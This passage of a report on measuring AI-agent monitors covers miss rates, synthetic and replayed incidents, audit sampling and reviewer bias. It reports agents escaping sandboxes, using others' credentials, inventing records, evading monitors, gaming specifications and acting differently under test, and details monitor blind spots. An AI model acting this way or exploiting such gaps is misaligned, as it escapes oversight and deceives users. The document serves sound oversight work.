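- Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples) include harmful answers and insecure code. For the answers, the researchers reused people's earlier judgements of which of two replies was better. For the code, they used existing pairs of secure and insecure programs.
- Sycophancy and bias (962 samples) covers answers swayed by a misleading hint. The researchers took questions with known answers and added hints such as a user's claim to be certain of the wrong one. A response counts as misbehaviour if it gives the hinted answer and as harmless if it gives the correct one.
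- Specification gaming (876 samples) means exploiting a loophole in a task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Two experts reviewed each response separately, and the researchers counted it as gaming only if both agreed.

These labels vary in quality. A reply can be worse than another without being misbehaviour, so some apparent misses in the first group may be labelling errors. The agreement rule makes the gaming labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases, which are probably the hardest for a monitor to classify.

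Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and most of the open models missed a large share of the misbehaviour. False alarm rates varied about as much. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed little but raised somewhat more false alarms, while two Llama 3.1 models flagged a lot of harmless work. GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast were among the few that balanced the two rates well.

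Some of this trade-off may reflect how readily each model flags a case rather than how well it distinguishes the two halves of a pair. Because the models gave yes-or-no verdicts, the benchmark can't show how they would perform at a different threshold or whether their scores are calibrated. The instructions also affected the results. When the researchers required monitors to quote evidence for a flag, the monitors missed fewer safety and permission violations but raised many more false alarms on the harmless versions. The same instruction did little for sycophancy, perhaps because a hint's influence is spread through the reasoning, with no single passage to quote. A benchmark result therefore applies to a model with particular instructions, and an organisation that changes them needs to rerun the test.

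The researchers also tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on up to 153,581 labelled examples. None of the solutions or reasoning in the training data appeared in the test. Training on code with safety and permission violations cut the miss rate for those violations from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but the same model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophantic answers produced low miss rates in almost every category, but only because the model flagged most cases, with false alarm rates between 64% and 93%. After training on the full set, the model still missed 70% of one group of gaming cases, up from 49% before any training.

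A team that tested only for insecure code would have concluded that fine-tuning had produced a nearly perfect monitor. Yang and colleagues tried only one small model and one training method, and larger models or other methods might generalise better. Still, the result is a good reason to report miss rates separately for each kind of misconduct.

AutoMonitor-Bench's samples also differ from a working monitor's traffic. Most of the requests and responses run from tens to several thousand tokens (word fragments), far less than an agent can produce in a day. Half the samples contain misconduct, so a monitor's precision will be far higher on the benchmark than on real traffic, where misconduct is rare. The researchers also mostly chose cheaper models, so the results don't show what the strongest ones can do.

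### Synthetic transcripts

An organisation can make test cases that are closer to its own traffic by creating its own examples of misbehaviour. Testers write a transcript in which an agent does something harmful, edit a harmful step into a real session, or set up a situation that tempts an agent to misbehave and record the result. OpenAI uses simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts alongside recorded incidents, according to Diario TI. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that some of OpenAI's simulated incidents involve advanced agents trying to evade or disable the monitors.

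A test case's label is most reliable when the harmful step is unambiguous and the tester planted it. The label is less reliable when a model decides how serious the planted failure is, as in Apollo Research's study, or when an agent misbehaves without being scripted to and someone has to interpret what it did.

Synthetic cases can differ from real ones in ways that make a monitor look better than it is. An edited transcript may contain a sudden change of style or a tool result that doesn't fit the files around it, and the monitor may flag the transcript because of that inconsistency and miss the harm itself. Testers can check for this by making similar but harmless edits. If a monitor flags 90% of transcripts with a planted harmful step but also 40% of those with a planted harmless one, much of its apparent recall may come from detecting the editing.

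A monitor's measured recall also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of exposed passwords and 40% of slow sabotage. On a test set with four password cases for every sabotage case, its recall is 84%. If real misconduct has the opposite mix, the monitor's recall in use is 51%. Testers tend to make more of the cases that are easy to write, and those may also be easy to catch.

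Agents can behave differently in artificial settings too. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI explains that models are getting better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed as tests, so an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look fake to the next. The company found that models that often reason about what an evaluation is meant to test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although it had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Transcripts from such tests may therefore contain more misconduct than real traffic does, or different kinds of misconduct.

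OpenAI's study also gives a reason to keep using artificial tests. Models that did better in the evaluation tended to do better in real use, so the evaluation was still useful for comparing models. The study measured agents' behaviour, not monitors' recall, but synthetic transcripts may be useful in a similar way. They can show that a new version of a monitor misses cases the old one caught, even if recall on synthetic transcripts shouldn't be reported as recall on real misconduct.

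OpenAI makes its tests more realistic in two ways. In the first, a model continues a real conversation with identifying details removed, while a second model simulates the tools from a snapshot of the code and the recorded results. The simulated results can still reveal that it is a test. In the second, auditor agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves, changing the task after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI says that eliciting such failures also lets it test whether its safeguards would catch them. No one has to imagine the misconduct in advance, although someone still has to confirm that it happened.

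### Replays of real incidents

A recorded incident avoids most doubts about realism, because the agents really did what the transcript records. The label comes from an investigation. OpenAI checked its understanding of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents first left their sandbox. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents well before they reached external services.

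That is a plausible inference about one incident, but the replay doesn't show how reliable the monitors are. The people who expanded the system already knew what it should have caught, so a good result was much more likely than on an incident nobody had studied, even if no one deliberately tuned the system to this case. The expanded system also lacks independent validation, because the outside test by METR and Redwood Research covered the version in use until 21 July, before the expansion.

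Knowing how many false alarms the same settings raise on ordinary traffic would also help, because a monitor that sends an alert every half hour would have alerted someone within 30 minutes of the escape anyway. A replay also can't establish what people would have done with the warning. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. This warning came weeks before the breach but wasn't enough to prevent it, and the company later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

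The replay was the second time OpenAI had made a claim about what a system would have done if it had been running. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August, had already concluded that the company's production safeguards, which were switched off during the evaluation, would have detected the incident as unsafe.

In September, the monitors flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes. This detection is better evidence than a replay because the system was running and nobody knew the answer beforehand. Business Today reports that a person was investigating while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. The case tested the whole path from the agent's action to a human decision, including parts that a replay leaves out.

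The September incident shows that the system can catch an escape within 15 minutes, but not how often it misses one. The incident is public because OpenAI detected it, and an escape that the monitors missed that month might still be unknown.

Anthropic has used past incidents to check a search of old transcripts. In July 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the automated search used to select the 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August while preparing material for METR, and the missed set contained a fourth incident.

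Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This was a sensible check, since missing a known incident would have shown that the search was inadequate. But finding four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. The uncertainty is greater still because all four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner and involved the same kind of misconfiguration, so the search might find incidents of that kind reliably and miss others entirely.

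### Problems that employees report

Employees sometimes notice misconduct by the agents they work with. If they report it without knowing whether the monitor flagged it, and someone confirms the report, the organisation has a labelled case from its own traffic. It can then calculate what share of these cases the monitor also caught.

The share of employee-reported cases that the monitor also caught is a fair estimate of its recall only if employees are equally likely to report the cases it catches and the ones it misses. Employees and the monitor probably both do better on obvious cases. Suppose agents misbehave in 200 sessions, 50 of them obviously. The monitor flags all 50 obvious cases and 30 of the 150 subtle ones, so its recall is 40%. If employees report 20 cases, all of them obvious, the monitor will have caught 100% of the reported cases.

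OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, argues in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that this result is weak evidence of the monitor's recall if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. A failure would have been more informative, because a monitor that misses something a busy engineer noticed has a serious gap.

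Reports from people can also reveal kinds of misconduct that no test includes. Sheahan argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however much testing came before. Her method uses a reasoning model to search users' responses for signs that something went wrong. Each confirmed failure of a new kind can become a test case, and testers can write variations on it to check whether the monitor recognises the type of misconduct or just that one example.

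### How much of the misconduct leads to action

Even a well-designed test can mislead if it measures only part of the system. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring from what the two have published, and it knew of no other company that had published anything about this kind of after-the-fact monitoring. It recommends that companies:

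1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the monitoring system sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make their synthetic attacks similar to the attacks a misaligned model might really carry out, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

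An outsider can use the first three figures to estimate end-to-end recall, the share of all bad sessions that somebody escalates. The following numbers are invented, and each percentage applies only to the sessions that got through the previous stage.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Bad sessions remaining, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers the session | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 810 |
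| Later filters keep it | 80% | 648 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 75% | 486 |

End-to-end recall is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or about 49%. A company that published only the monitor's flag rate would report 90%, even though more than half of the bad sessions were missed at some stage. Raising the monitor's recall from 90% to 99% would be very difficult technically and would lift end-to-end recall only to 53%. Raising the reviewers' escalation rate from 75% to 90% would lift it to 58%.

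The multiplication is valid only if each stage's rate is measured on the kind of cases that reach that stage. If the filters keep mostly subtle cases but a company tests its reviewers on obvious ones, the reviewers' measured rate will be too high. The simplest solution is to insert synthetic transcripts where real ones enter the system and follow each one through to the human decision. Reviewers must not know which cases are tests. The company still has to measure coverage separately, because delivering test transcripts to the monitor doesn't show which real transcripts never reach it.

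OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside monitoring, mainly in unusual or local set-ups, according to SecurityBrief. METR and Redwood Research later estimated that about 10% of Codex traffic went unreviewed. Both figures may be correct, because a company can count a workload as covered even if the monitor fails to review some of its sessions. The relevant figure for end-to-end recall is the share of sessions actually reviewed.

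### Why the test set should stay sealed

People who build a monitor need cases with known answers. They try different instructions on them, look at what the monitor missed and try again. If they then report its performance on those same cases, the figure will be too high, even if everyone acted honestly.

Part of the inflation comes from choosing the best result. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a monitor's instructions, each with a true recall of 80%, and tests them all on the same 100 bad transcripts. By chance, each version's measured recall will vary around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, but only about 80% on fresh transcripts. The inflation is smaller if the versions tend to miss the same cases, and larger if the test set is small.

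The team can also fit the monitor to particular cases without meaning to. If the monitor misses a transcript in which an agent deletes a backup, someone may add a line about backups to its instructions. The monitor then passes that case, but may be no better at recognising other kinds of destructive action. Tuning can distort comparisons between models too, as it did when OpenAI compared Sol, Terra and Luna using instructions tuned for Sol.

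The usual remedy is to keep two sets of cases. The monitor owner, the team that builds and runs the monitor, uses one set for development. A validator independent of that team keeps the other sealed and uses it only to test a finished version. The sealed set needs harmless cases as well as bad ones, because otherwise a monitor that flags everything would pass.

The validator needs some cases from sources other than those used for the development set, and some types of misconduct that the monitor owner hasn't worked on. Keeping individual transcripts separate isn't enough. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the training and test examples didn't overlap. The fine-tuned model missed no violations of the kind it had trained on, but it missed 86% of the gaming in code. A sealed set made by the same method as the development set would have contained only the first kind, so it wouldn't have revealed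 the misses in code.

A sealed set also loses its value with use. If the validator names the transcripts that the monitor missed, the owner can fix those cases, which will inflate the next score. The owner can learn even from overall scores by submitting version after version and keeping the best. The validator can limit the number of attempts, report only miss and false alarm rates for broad categories, and replace cases that the owner has learned about. The monitor's logs may also store every transcript that it scores, including the sealed ones, so they need attention too.

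Real incidents are hard to keep hidden from a monitor's builders, because an organisation's staff usually learn about them and start fixing the monitor at once. The validator can instead keep a copy of the monitor from before anyone knew about the incident and replay the incident through it. This shows whether the monitor could have caught something its builders had not seen. Comparing the result with that of the updated version shows how much the monitor improved after they had seen it.

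## How people audit a monitor's decisions on live traffic

People have to read some of the traffic a monitor did not flag to estimate how many bad transcripts it misses. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic when it described how it monitors its internal coding agents in March 2026.

An audit takes six steps:

1. Define the population. "Every transcript from internal coding agents that the monitor scored in October" is specific enough to sample from, and "our agent traffic" is not. The auditors also choose the unit, such as a session or a whole task, and record which versions of the agent and the monitor were running.
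2. Draw the audit sample. A validator picks flagged and unflagged transcripts with a random number generator, giving every transcript a known chance of selection above zero.
3. Hide the monitor's verdict. Reviewers get the transcript without its score, its flag or the monitor's explanation, and flagged and unflagged cases arrive in one shuffled queue.
4. Have two people label each transcript independently. Both apply the same written rule to the same evidence, and neither sees the other's label. They need an "undecided" option besides "bad" and "harmless", because some transcripts don't contain enough evidence.
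5. Settle disagreements. A third person reads both reviewers' reasons, checks the logs and decides. The auditors keep the original labels, because they need them to measure how reliable the reviewers are.
6. Estimate the error rates and report the uncertainty, including how the result would change if the undecided cases were bad.

Shortcuts in the second step can waste much of the work. Reading many transcripts from a few training runs is easier than reading a few from every run, but transcripts from the same run tend to resemble each other. If auditors pick 100 runs, read 30 transcripts from each, and the correlation within a run is 0.1, their 3,000 transcripts provide only as much information as about 770 independent ones (3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1)).

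### How much a clean sample can support

The monitor in the earlier example read 1,000,000 transcripts and flagged 1,000, and reviewers confirmed 400 of those as bad. Its recall depends on how many of the other 999,000 are bad. Suppose auditors label a random 3,000 of those 999,000 and find no bad ones. The best single estimate is zero misses and 100% recall, but auditors could easily get the same result with a monitor whose recall is much lower.

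The rule of three applies here as it does to a perfect score on known cases. If a random sample of *n* unflagged transcripts contains no bad ones, the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged transcripts that are bad is about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true share is *m*, the chance that all *n* are harmless is about e^(−*mn*), which falls to 5% when *mn* is about 3. With 3,000 transcripts the limit is 1 in 1,000, and at that limit the monitor would have 999 misses and a recall of 29%. To support a claim of 80% recall, reviewers would need to rule out more than 100 misses, or 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 transcripts with no bad ones among them.

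The limits get worse quickly if the auditors find anything:

| Unflagged transcripts labelled | Misses found | Estimated misses in all 999,000 | Estimated recall | Lowest recall compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 333 | 55% | 20% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 33 | 92% | 72% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 100 | 80% | 61% |

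If a monitor's true recall is exactly 80%, a sample of 30,000 would be clean only 5% of the time. Even with 95% recall, it would be clean only about half the time, so an organisation that wants to demonstrate 80% recall needs either a considerably better monitor or a larger sample. Undecided cases matter just as much. When reviewers can't decide about two of 3,000 transcripts, estimated recall is 100% if both are harmless and 38% if both are bad.

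If two people each labelled all 30,000 transcripts at ten minutes per transcript, the work would take 10,000 hours in total. Spreading the audit over many months makes the workload manageable, and OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. But if the agents or the monitor change during those months, the pooled estimate averages over different versions and may not describe the current one.

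The precision of an audit depends on the number of transcripts sampled and hardly at all on their share of traffic. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece, criticises organisations that rely on a fixed percentage. In its hypothetical example, an insurer's output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 after it adopts AI, while its reviewers cut their sample from 10% to 5%. The new sample gives a better estimate of the error rate because it contains 250 decisions instead of 100, but it protects customers less because the number of decisions that nobody reads rises from 900 to 4,750. An audit sample is too small to catch most bad cases, so its value has to come from the estimate it provides.

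### Sampling some transcripts more heavily

Auditors can reduce the number of labels they need if they have some idea where the misses are. In stratified sampling, they divide the unflagged transcripts into groups, called strata, and sample some more heavily than others. Each miss they find then counts for as many transcripts as it represents. If stratum *h* contains *Nₕ* transcripts and the auditors find *xₕ* misses among the *nₕ* they label, the estimated total is

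Σ *Nₕxₕ* / *nₕ*.

Suppose 100 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts are bad, and most of those are in two fairly small groups. The auditors don't know the numbers in the third column.

| Stratum | Transcripts | True misses | Labelled | Misses found | Transcripts represented by each one labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the threshold | 9,000 | 60 | 1,200 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Lower score, but the agent used passwords or outside connections | 90,000 | 30 | 2,700 | 1 | 33.3 |
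| Everything else | 900,000 | 10 | 4,800 | 0 | 187.5 |

The estimate is 8 × 7.5 + 1 × 33.3, or about 93 misses, which gives a recall of 81%. The audit used 8,700 labels, and a simple random sample would have needed about 30,000 for the same standard error (about 58 misses). Auditors need the fewest labels when they sample each stratum in proportion to *Nₕ*√(*pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*)), where *pₕ* is their best guess at the share of bad transcripts in that stratum.

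Ignoring the weights would make the estimate badly wrong. Nine misses in 8,700 labels is about 1 in 1,000, and applying that rate to all the unflagged transcripts would give about 1,030 misses and a recall of 28%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the trade-off in sampling rare cases more heavily with 1,000 pieces of work: 950 routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A sample of 100 in those proportions includes only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 of each kind, one miss changes it by 2.5 points, but the results need reweighting to describe the original mix.

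The saving in the table also depends on the auditors having guessed correctly that the largest stratum contains few misses. They found none in 4,800 of its transcripts, so the usual formula for the standard error would treat the stratum as contributing zero misses, with no uncertainty. But by the rule of three, it could contain more than 560. Ruling out more than 50 there would take 54,000 clean transcripts. Stratification makes the estimate more precise when misses are concentrated where the auditors look, but it does little to reduce the number of transcripts they must review to guarantee that there are few misses elsewhere.

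Auditors shouldn't choose strata by the monitor's score alone. A monitor that doesn't recognise a kind of misconduct may give it a very low score, which would put it in the group that auditors sample least. They also need strata for cases where they expect the monitor to fail, whatever its score: sessions that last for days, work that several agents share, tasks from a newly released model, and types of misconduct that the monitor missed in tests. They should still label some of the remaining traffic, because nobody can list every blind spot in advance.

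An experiment with model judges supports caution about relying on the models' own uncertainty. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) compares rules for choosing which automated labels people should check. Choosing the cases where the judges were least certain worked about as well as choosing at random, and choosing those where several judges disagreed worked markedly worse. A rule that learned where the errors were as human labels came in needed 10.4% fewer labels than random choice for an equally narrow interval. It did nearly as well as a rule with perfect knowledge of how variable the errors were. The reduction is modest compared with the one in the table, where the misses were far more concentrated. The paper's intervals also remain valid however often auditors look at the results, so auditors can stop as soon as the estimate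 is precise enough. With an ordinary interval, checking repeatedly and using the results to decide when to stop makes the stated confidence too high.

### Correcting many automated labels with a few human ones

Another way to save human work is to have a model label every transcript and use people to measure how far its labels are off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues described this method, prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023. It has since appeared in papers on model judges, including *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). Both also cite work on the Rogan–Gladen correction, an earlier formula for correcting a base rate for a judge's errors.

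Let *f* be the model's label for a transcript and *y* the human one, with 1 for bad and 0 for harmless. If the model labels all *N* transcripts and people label a random *n* of them, the estimated share of bad transcripts is

(1/*N*) Σ *fᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yⱼ* − *fⱼ*).

The first term is the model's estimate for the whole population. The second term, added as a correction, is the model's average error on the transcripts that people checked. Even a badly biased model leaves the final estimate unbiased, as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random.

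Suppose a model labels 100,000 transcripts and flags 12% of them as cases where agents exceeded their instructions. Auditors label a random 1,000 of the 100,000. They find 30 transcripts that the model wrongly flagged and 10 violations that it missed, so the correction is (10 − 30) / 1,000, or −2 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points. With only the 1,000 human labels, the interval would have been about ±1.9 points, and the auditors would have needed roughly 2,200 labels to match the precision of the combined method.

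This works because the model and the people disagreed on only 4% of transcripts, while 10% were bad. When *N* is large, the variance of the estimate is about Var(*y* − *f*) / *n*, compared with Var(*y*) / *n* for human labels alone. For yes-or-no labels, Var(*y* − *f*) is close to the disagreement rate and Var(*y*) is close to the base rate when both rates are small. The automated labels therefore help only if disagreements are rarer than the events being counted.

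That condition is very hard to meet when misconduct is rare. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is bad, a model that wrongly flags just 1 in 1,000 makes the standard error about three times as large as it would be without the model. A refinement called PPI++ reduces this risk by multiplying the model's labels by a weight estimated from the data. If the labels are unhelpful, they get little weight, and the auditors again rely mostly on human labels.

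In the example of a million transcripts, suppose a stronger model rereads the 999,000 that the monitor passed and calls 300 of them bad, and people label a random 3,000 of the 999,000. Most samples of this size contain few or no disagreements between the people and the model, and each disagreement shifts the estimated number of misses by 333. With no disagreements, the estimate stays at 300. If people find one bad transcript that the model called harmless, the estimate rises to 633. If they instead find one harmless transcript that the model called bad, it falls to −33, which is impossible. Even a sample with no disagreements doesn't validate the model, because the model could still have wrongly called nearly 1 in 1,000 transcripts harmless.

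It makes more sense to have people read all 300 transcripts that the stronger model called bad, which takes far less work than labelling 3,000. They can then spend the remaining effort on a sample of the transcripts that both models passed. This way they count the misses in the first group directly and only have to estimate those in the second.

### OpenAI's random 5%

OpenAI randomly selects 5% of the traffic that its activation probes don't flag and sends it to Layer 1, the language model that reviews agents' work. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Because this is a random sample of unflagged traffic, OpenAI can use it to estimate what the probes miss.

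Suppose the probes pass 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The random pass sends 50,000 of them to Layer 1, including about five bad ones. If Layer 1 recognises four, multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 80 misses. Someone has to remove Layer 1's false alarms before multiplying, because each one would add 20 to the estimate. Layer 1 makes a sample this large practical, since few organisations could have people read 50,000 transcripts. If Layer 1 and the investigations after it found nothing, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 60 misses per million transcripts, counting only those that the later layers can recognise.

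That restriction is the main weakness of the method. Because the next reader is a model, the estimate leaves out any misconduct that both the probes and Layer 1 miss. If Layer 1 recognises only half of the kinds of misconduct that the probes miss, the estimate will be about half the true number, however many transcripts Layer 1 reads. The two layers may miss fairly different kinds of misconduct, since one examines activations and the other reads text, but measuring how different they are requires independent labels.

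The 5% pass also tests only the probes. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, as NDTV Profit explains, so the pass provides no information about misses in either. The pass is also unlikely to catch a bad transcript that the probes overlook, because the transcript has only a 1 in 20 chance of reaching Layer 1.

OpenAI could turn the 5% pass into a fuller audit by having people label a random sample of a few thousand transcripts that Layer 1 read and cleared. The same approach would work for Codex and reinforcement learning traffic, where Layer 1 reads everything first. OpenAI also lists other ways it evaluates its monitoring, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the system) and audits of current internal traffic.

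### How reliable the reviewers are

The two sets of labels allow auditors to measure how consistently people apply the rule, but the simplest statistic is misleading when bad cases are rare. Two reviewers who call all 3,000 transcripts harmless without reading them agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

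κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is observed agreement and *pₑ* is agreement expected by chance. In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail 5, and split on the other 10. They agree on 90%, but chance alone would produce 82%, so kappa is only about 0.44. For the two reviewers who call everything harmless, observed and expected agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

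Reviewers' agreement on the bad cases is often a clearer measure. In Jarmak's example, each grader fails 10 items and the other fails only 5 of those, so agreement on failures is 50%. If all 15 items that at least one grader failed are really bad, the overlap can also be used to estimate how many bad items both missed. Each grader caught half of the other's failures, which suggests that each catches about half of all bad items. That puts the total at about 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, including five that neither found. This estimate assumes that the graders' misses are unrelated. In practice, both probably miss the subtle cases, so the real total is likely to be higher.

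Reviewers can also agree with each other because they have all seen the monitor's verdict. People tend to go along with a machine's recommendation, which is known as automation bias, and a reviewer who sees a score of 0.02 may read the transcript less carefully than one who sees 0.7. Hiding the verdict prevents this during the audit, but reviewers who handle the monitor's alerts normally see it. An organisation can measure the effect by showing the verdict for a random half of a set of transcripts and hiding it for the rest. If reviewers call 20% of the transcripts that the monitor passed bad when the verdict is hidden, but 12% when it is shown, the verdict is influencing their judgement.

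The agent's own explanation can have a similar influence, and it is much harder to hide from reviewers because it is part of the transcript. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that people reviewing an agent's code read its account of what it did and why, and tend to accept the stated intent. The researchers relied on public descriptions of how the laboratories work, so they identified a plausible weakness but didn't measure how often it leads to mistakes. Automated monitors may have the same problem, since one flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning.

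Leaving out the agent's explanation would remove useful evidence, including any passage where the agent admits breaking a rule. A compromise is to have reviewers record a provisional label based on the user's request, the agent's actions and their results before they read the explanation. The auditors can then see which explanations changed a label and check whether the change was justified.

The same analysis describes a slower version of the problem. As agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, reviewers increasingly judge what is normal by comparing it with earlier work by agents. If the agents always handle passwords carelessly, reviewers start to see that as normal. A written rule about what agents may do gives reviewers a standard that doesn't change as the code does.

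Human review capacity limits all of these audits. According to Help Net Security, people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week in the company's layered monitoring system. At that rate, an audit of 3,000 transcripts would take almost two years, and one of 30,000 would take about 19 years. Reading full transcripts would probably take longer, but a summary can leave out the step an auditor needs to see.

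A team that small can't establish the monitor's overall recall. After ten weeks it would have read 300 transcripts. Even if all of them were harmless, up to 1% of the unflagged traffic could still be harmful, which in the running example would be almost 10,000 misses. If the team instead drew all 300 from the 9,000 transcripts that scored just below the threshold and found nothing harmful, that would limit the misses in that group to about 90. This result is useful even though it doesn't cover the other 990,000 transcripts. Rushing to read more is a poor alternative, because tired or hurried reviewers may overlook the cases the audit is meant to find.

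### Fictional threats in airport screening

Airport security screeners search for threats that almost never appear, and that rarity makes them more likely to miss one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats in X-Ray Baggage* reviews experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they were less willing to report a target, so they also raised fewer false alarms. They decided more quickly that nothing was there and looked at fewer objects in each image.

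Transcript reviewers face an even larger contrast. In the running example, 40% of flagged transcripts are bad, compared with 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged ones. A reviewer who knows that a queue contains only unflagged transcripts has good reason to expect no bad ones. Mixing the 1,000 flagged transcripts with 3,000 unflagged ones raises the share of bad transcripts to about 10%, which is another reason to shuffle the queue in the third step of the audit.

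Many airports make threats appear more often with threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of real luggage. Screeners get frequent feedback on whether they found the fictional threats, which they almost never get in real work. The airport also records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats they detect. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

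The method works as a test only if the fictional threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. After correcting for the extra misses they had deliberately included, they found that 24% of the images had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe. Another common problem was an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The rate was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats placed in a bag.

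Some of the 88% may therefore reflect screeners spotting the projection instead of the weapon. The researchers warn that screeners could even learn to look for flaws in the images at the expense of real threats. They still conclude that the method serves its purpose, because about two-thirds of the images looked realistic, but they did not test whether projection makes screeners better at finding real weapons.

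An organisation can adapt the airport method by placing seeded cases in its reviewers' queue. The parts that address rarity and lack of feedback transfer best, since transcript reviewers have both problems. Seeded cases make bad transcripts less rare, show reviewers what they missed and let the organisation measure how much they catch. It can also check for fatigue by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift.

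Other parts of baggage screening transfer less well to transcript review. A screener searches one image for objects that are prohibited whatever the passenger intended. A transcript reviewer may have to follow hours of work and decide whether the user had authorised it, so a seeded case needs an answer that follows clearly from the written rule. That excludes many of the ambiguous cases in which reviewers most need practice. Skill at reading X-ray images also takes many hours to develop, and *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that international regulations require both initial and recurrent training. A few seeded cases a month are unlikely to replace such training.

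Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded cases, but not which ones they are. When a reviewer escalates one, the system has to identify it as a test before anybody pauses an agent or changes a password. Auditors have to leave seeded cases out of their estimates of the monitor's performance on real traffic.

They can, however, use the reviewers' catch rate to correct those estimates. Suppose reviewers find three misses in 30,000 unflagged transcripts, which gives an estimated recall of 80%. Suppose they also catch 30 of 40 seeded cases. If they catch 75% of real misses too, the sample contained about four, the estimated total number of misses rises to about 133, and recall falls to 75%, assuming the reviewers overlooked none of the bad transcripts among the flagged ones. With only 40 seeded cases, the catch rate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction. If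 the seeded cases are easier to spot than real misconduct, reviewers catch less than 75% of what the monitor misses, and the monitor's true recall is even lower.

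## Checking that the monitor is running, complete and unaltered

An audit of live traffic begins with the transcripts a monitor has scored, so it can't show which sessions never reached the monitor or which alerts never reached a person. A lack of alerts doesn't show that the monitor is working, because people would also receive no alerts if it were off, disconnected or unable to deliver them.

How much people can learn from a quiet period depends on how often the monitor normally raises alerts. Suppose alerts arrive independently at an average of λ a week, and in any given week there is a 1% chance that the monitor is down. A working monitor stays silent all week with probability e^(−λ), so after a silent week the probability that it is down is

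0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99e^(−λ)).

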